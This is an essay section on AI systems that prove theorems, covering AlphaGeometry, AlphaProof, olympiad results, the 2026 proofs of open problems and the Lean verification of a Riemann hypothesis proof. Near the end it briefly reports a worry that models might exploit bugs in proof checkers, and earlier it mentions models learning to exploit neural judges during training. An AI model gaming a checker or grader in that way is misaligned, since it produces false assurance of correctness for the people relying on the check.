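AI systems that prove theorems vindicate part of the prediction. In 2024 the strongest were hybrids, which fits the claim that hybrids would have an advantage. A year later language models did at least as well by writing proofs in ordinary prose, and in 2026 they helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Proof checkers such as Lean now matter most for confirming that finished proofs are correct. AI companies have published little about how much these checkers also help models find proofs or learn to find them, so this is only partly known.

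Mathematics is a favorable test for neurosymbolic hybrids because its rules are exact and a program can check every step of a formal proof. If hybrids lose their advantage even in mathematics, it is hard to see why they would keep one in fields where the rules are vague.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in Nature in January 2024, is about as clear a hybrid as anyone has built. It has a symbolic engine that knows the rules of geometry and a small language model with 151 million weights. They take turns:

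1. The engine starts from the facts in the problem, such as which lengths are equal, and applies its rules to get new facts.
2. It repeats this until it reaches the statement to be proved or can deduce nothing more.
3. If it is stuck, the language model reads the problem and proposes a construction, such as a new point or line.
4. The engine adds the construction to its facts and goes back to deducing.

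For example, suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot prove this from that one fact. The language model proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC, which gives BD = CD. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three of their side lengths match. They are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

The engine can use its rules to deduce what follows from a diagram, but the rules don't specify what to add to it, and there are endless points one could add. Bengio thought classical symbolic AI lacked a trained intuition for this sort of choice.

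The language model learned that intuition without seeing any human proofs. A program drew hundreds of millions of random diagrams, and the engine deduced what it could about each one and traced which points each conclusion depended on. When a proof needed a point that the conclusion didn't mention, like D in the example, the program treated that point as a construction, and the model learned to propose it. The process produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million included a construction.

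Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, and compared it with several partial versions:

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing the whole proof | 0 |
| Engine with its deduction rules only | 7 |
| Engine with algebra for angles, ratios and distances | 14 |
| The same engine, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
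| The same engine, with hand-written rules for choosing constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The full engine solved 14 problems alone. Adding the trained language model raised the total to 25, close to the 26 or so that an average gold medallist would solve. GPT-4's suggestions added only one problem to the engine's 14, so a general language model of the time could not replace one trained on the engine's own output. These results strongly support the advantage claim, because the hybrid beat both of its parts by a wide margin.

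The language model turned out to be less important than the table suggests. Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined a similar engine with Wu's method, a technique from the 1970s that turns geometry into polynomial equations. Their system used no neural network and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. In 2025 HAGeo, a purely symbolic program that chooses its constructions with hand-written heuristics, solved 28, overtaking the hybrid on the test that had made the hybrid famous. HAGeo's designers knew the test problems in advance, so the comparison favors it.

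Other leading systems of 2024 relied on symbols. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) mentions AlphaGeometry together with Numina, which won a prize that year with a model that turned math questions into Python code.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaGeometry's engine handles only geometry, but Lean can express almost any kind of mathematics. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. Lean keeps a list of what is known and what is still to be proved, and each tactic changes that list. If a tactic breaks the rules, Lean returns an error.

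In a proof that the square of an even number n is even, the first tactic might write n as 2k. The goal is now to show that (2k)² is even. A second tactic rewrites (2k)² as 2 × 2k², which is even by definition, so no goals remain. Lean would reject a tactic that wrote n as 2k + 1, because that doesn't follow from n being even.

Choosing the next tactic is hard because there are infinitely many. In an earlier system, OpenAI dealt with this by having a language model propose tactics during the search. OpenAI trained the model on problems of varying difficulty, so that success on easy ones led to harder ones.

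DeepMind's AlphaProof did something similar on a much larger scale. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each position is, Lean runs the tactics, and a search like AlphaGo's chooses which branch to explore next. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that worked. DeepMind used a language model to translate existing problems into millions of Lean statements for practice. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. On the hardest problems, it also generated many variants and trained on those before trying again.

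In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's olympiad, including one that only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of the geometry system, solved a fourth. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

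AlphaProof is a hybrid by almost any definition. It used symbols in all four possible places, since Lean was part of the design, supplied the reward in training, served as a tool during the search and checked the result. Its success is good evidence for the advantage claim as things stood in 2024. A user in the Lean Zulip chat (2025) recalled that Lean had been the first way to do well at the olympiad and, at the time, the only one.

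### Gold medals in ordinary language

The same user added that this was starting to change. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six new olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to Scientific American, it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or any mathematical software. Three former medallists graded its proofs, and only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Willison quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who called it a next-word prediction machine with "no tools no nothing".

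Google DeepMind got the same score with a version of Gemini, and the olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions. DeepMind said the model worked in natural language from start to finish, within the time limit. That rules out a search in Lean like AlphaProof's, although the statement is narrower than OpenAI's about tools.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that progress would stall, and against the idea that a system needs a symbolic engine for hard reasoning. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers, and at least OpenAI's model had no symbolic help while it worked.

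Aristotle, a hybrid from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the same six problems. Systems with and without a proof checker had therefore reached the same level by 2025, so the success of those without one doesn't show that Lean had been holding AI back. The hybrid's proofs were easier to check.

Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind explained in detail how it had trained its model, so Lean might have supplied some of the rewards. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, shows that such rewards aren't necessary. DeepSeek trained it using grades from a second language model, which assessed proofs written in ordinary language and had itself learned from marks given by human experts. The finished system also solved five of the 2025 problems. Earlier that year DeepSeek had avoided neural judges when training R1, because models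 learned to exploit them, so it was not obvious that training with one would work. DeepSeek started from a model that had already learned from a lot of mathematics and code, but it did not use a proof checker to determine which proofs were right.

### The research results of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that fit on a page or two. In 2026, language models moved on to unsolved problems. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, the company published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no real progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each.

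In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. This took far more computing power. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* cites OpenAI's figures of about 10,000 agents working at once and 88 hours to reach a solution.

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The interesting zeros all lie in a strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians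 had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges, and the OpenAI model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip.

Most of the results were general proofs. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases. Brute-force search is therefore unlikely to have produced most of the release.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and came without a conventional paper.

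### Was Lean used to find the proofs?

Lean can guide the search for a proof, supply rewards in training or only confirm a finished proof, and only in the first case is the system a hybrid while it works. The makers' accounts answer the question unevenly:

| Result | While finding the proof | In training | After finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean checked every step | Lean supplied the reward | Already checked |
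| OpenAI's olympiad model, 2025 | No | Not disclosed | No, people graded it |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | No | No, a language model graded proofs | No |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, in a further 17 hours |
| October release, 2026 | Not disclosed, but most results had no Lean proof | Not disclosed | For some results |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Not fully disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |

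In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that the company would add others as it obtained them. A few days later, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. In November, the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard put the share at about 45% of the papers, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put it at about a third of the results.

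By any of these figures, more than half of the solved problems have no Lean proof. If the model had searched for proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof did, every solved problem would have come with one. It must therefore have found most of its proofs in some other form, presumably ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). Lean catches errors of this kind, so those arguments had evidently not passed a Lean check.

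The model could still have used Lean or Python for parts of its work. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which tools the model had. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues report that only those ten came with their prompts. The zeta function result is even less clear, because OpenAI says it didn't come from the standard procedure.

In other reported cases, the Lean version was written after the discovery. Anthropic says that Claude and a staff member wrote the Lean version of an earlier result about the zeta function, from August, while two mathematicians were examining the finished work. For Navier–Stokes, the 17 hours of translation also came after the 88 hours of searching.

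But translating a proof into Lean can involve more than copying it out. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one. If they are right, the agents that wrote the Lean version found at least part of a different argument, and could run the checker as they worked. The written proof itself would then not have been formally checked.

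The Riemann proof is the hardest case to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, whose timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with an idea from OpenAI's release. By this account, Alpöge worked out how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The crucial suggestions he describes are mathematical ideas that a proof checker doesn't supply, such as how long a certain chain of constructions should be.

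Lean probably contributed a great deal to the rest. An agent that writes formal proofs normally runs the checker on each piece, reads the errors and tries again. In an argument too long for anyone to read, some of those errors could well have been real gaps that needed new mathematics. The neural network, with a mathematician's guidance, seems to have found the overall argument, while the hybrid of network and Lean made sure that every step was correct. Nobody has published a test of the same model on the same problem without Lean, which would separate the two contributions.

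### "Clever leveraging of Lean"

Marcus (2026) raised this issue the day after the October release, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He wrote that the new system might be a legitimate step towards artificial general intelligence, or it might just be "clever leveraging of Lean" and of synthetic data (training examples generated by software) in a field where programs can check the answers. In the second case, the ability might not extend beyond mathematics. He said that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which was true.

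He was right that the architecture and training were undisclosed, as they still are, but wrong that nothing was known about the failure rate. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI also disclosed that an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out the huge teams of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

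Marcus's second possibility might support his earlier predictions, depending on how the model used Lean. If it went back and forth with Lean on each problem, the results would be a success for a hybrid and would support the advantage claim. But many of the results have no Lean proofs, so this is unlikely to explain the results in general.

If Lean instead graded practice proofs during training, as simple programs graded R1's answers, the results would count against the claim that symbolic tools must be built into the system, but not against the looser view that progress needs symbols somewhere. The same is true of results from training on synthetic data, even if a symbolic engine generated the data, as one did for AlphaGeometry.

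The other half of his remark is about generality, on which opinion is divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of dangers from AI, responded to the Riemann proof by arguing that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test. He accepts that the results may depend on having a reliable check, but thinks such checks exist in many important fields, including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers it possible that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

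Generality matters for judging how close AI is to human intelligence, but the stall claim would be wrong even if a network could only prove theorems. Marcus's doubts in 2022 were about reasoning, and mathematical proof is reasoning in its purest form. Such a network would still have made enormous progress in reasoning.

### How people know that the Riemann proof is right

Proof checkers give the trust claim its best support. When Alpöge released the proof, nobody had read it from beginning to end. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, nevertheless expresses full confidence that it is correct. Volunteers had checked four things:

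1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem that the code proves is that statement. Otherwise a library could redefine the zeta function as something simpler and prove an easy theorem with a famous name. Two independent programs compared the statements.
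4. The proof is valid. Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It covered all 175,187 files and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the shorter version also passed.

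The extra checkers guard against errors in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen a model do this unasked. In response, people wrote checkers that come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false theorem, and two of these checked the Riemann proof.

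This is close to the pairing of a language model with a formal system that Lenat and Marcus proposed in 2023. The Unique Games proof illustrates the need for this pairing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that result for many years and found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. But the proof has a Lean certificate, so Aaronson was fairly sure from the first day that it was right.

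The old gap in the argument for logic remains, however, because a proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. A few days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems OpenAI said it had solved. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that many of those results had still not gone through the full set of tests. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because mathematicians had written and vetted the formal version long before.

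Some mathematicians don't think a certificate is enough. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but that this amounts to an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Mathematicians are still far from being able to do this with the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces its main step to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

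A certificate also shows only that one proof is trustworthy, not that the system that wrote it is. Claude's success here is little evidence of whether its medical advice is reliable, since medicine has no equivalent of Lean to check that advice. The claim about trust concerned AI in general, and mathematics is the field where a formal check is easiest to provide.

Human proofs also need checking. When the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that people had written and reviewed.

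Neural networks can do some of the checking too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with the help of AI models.
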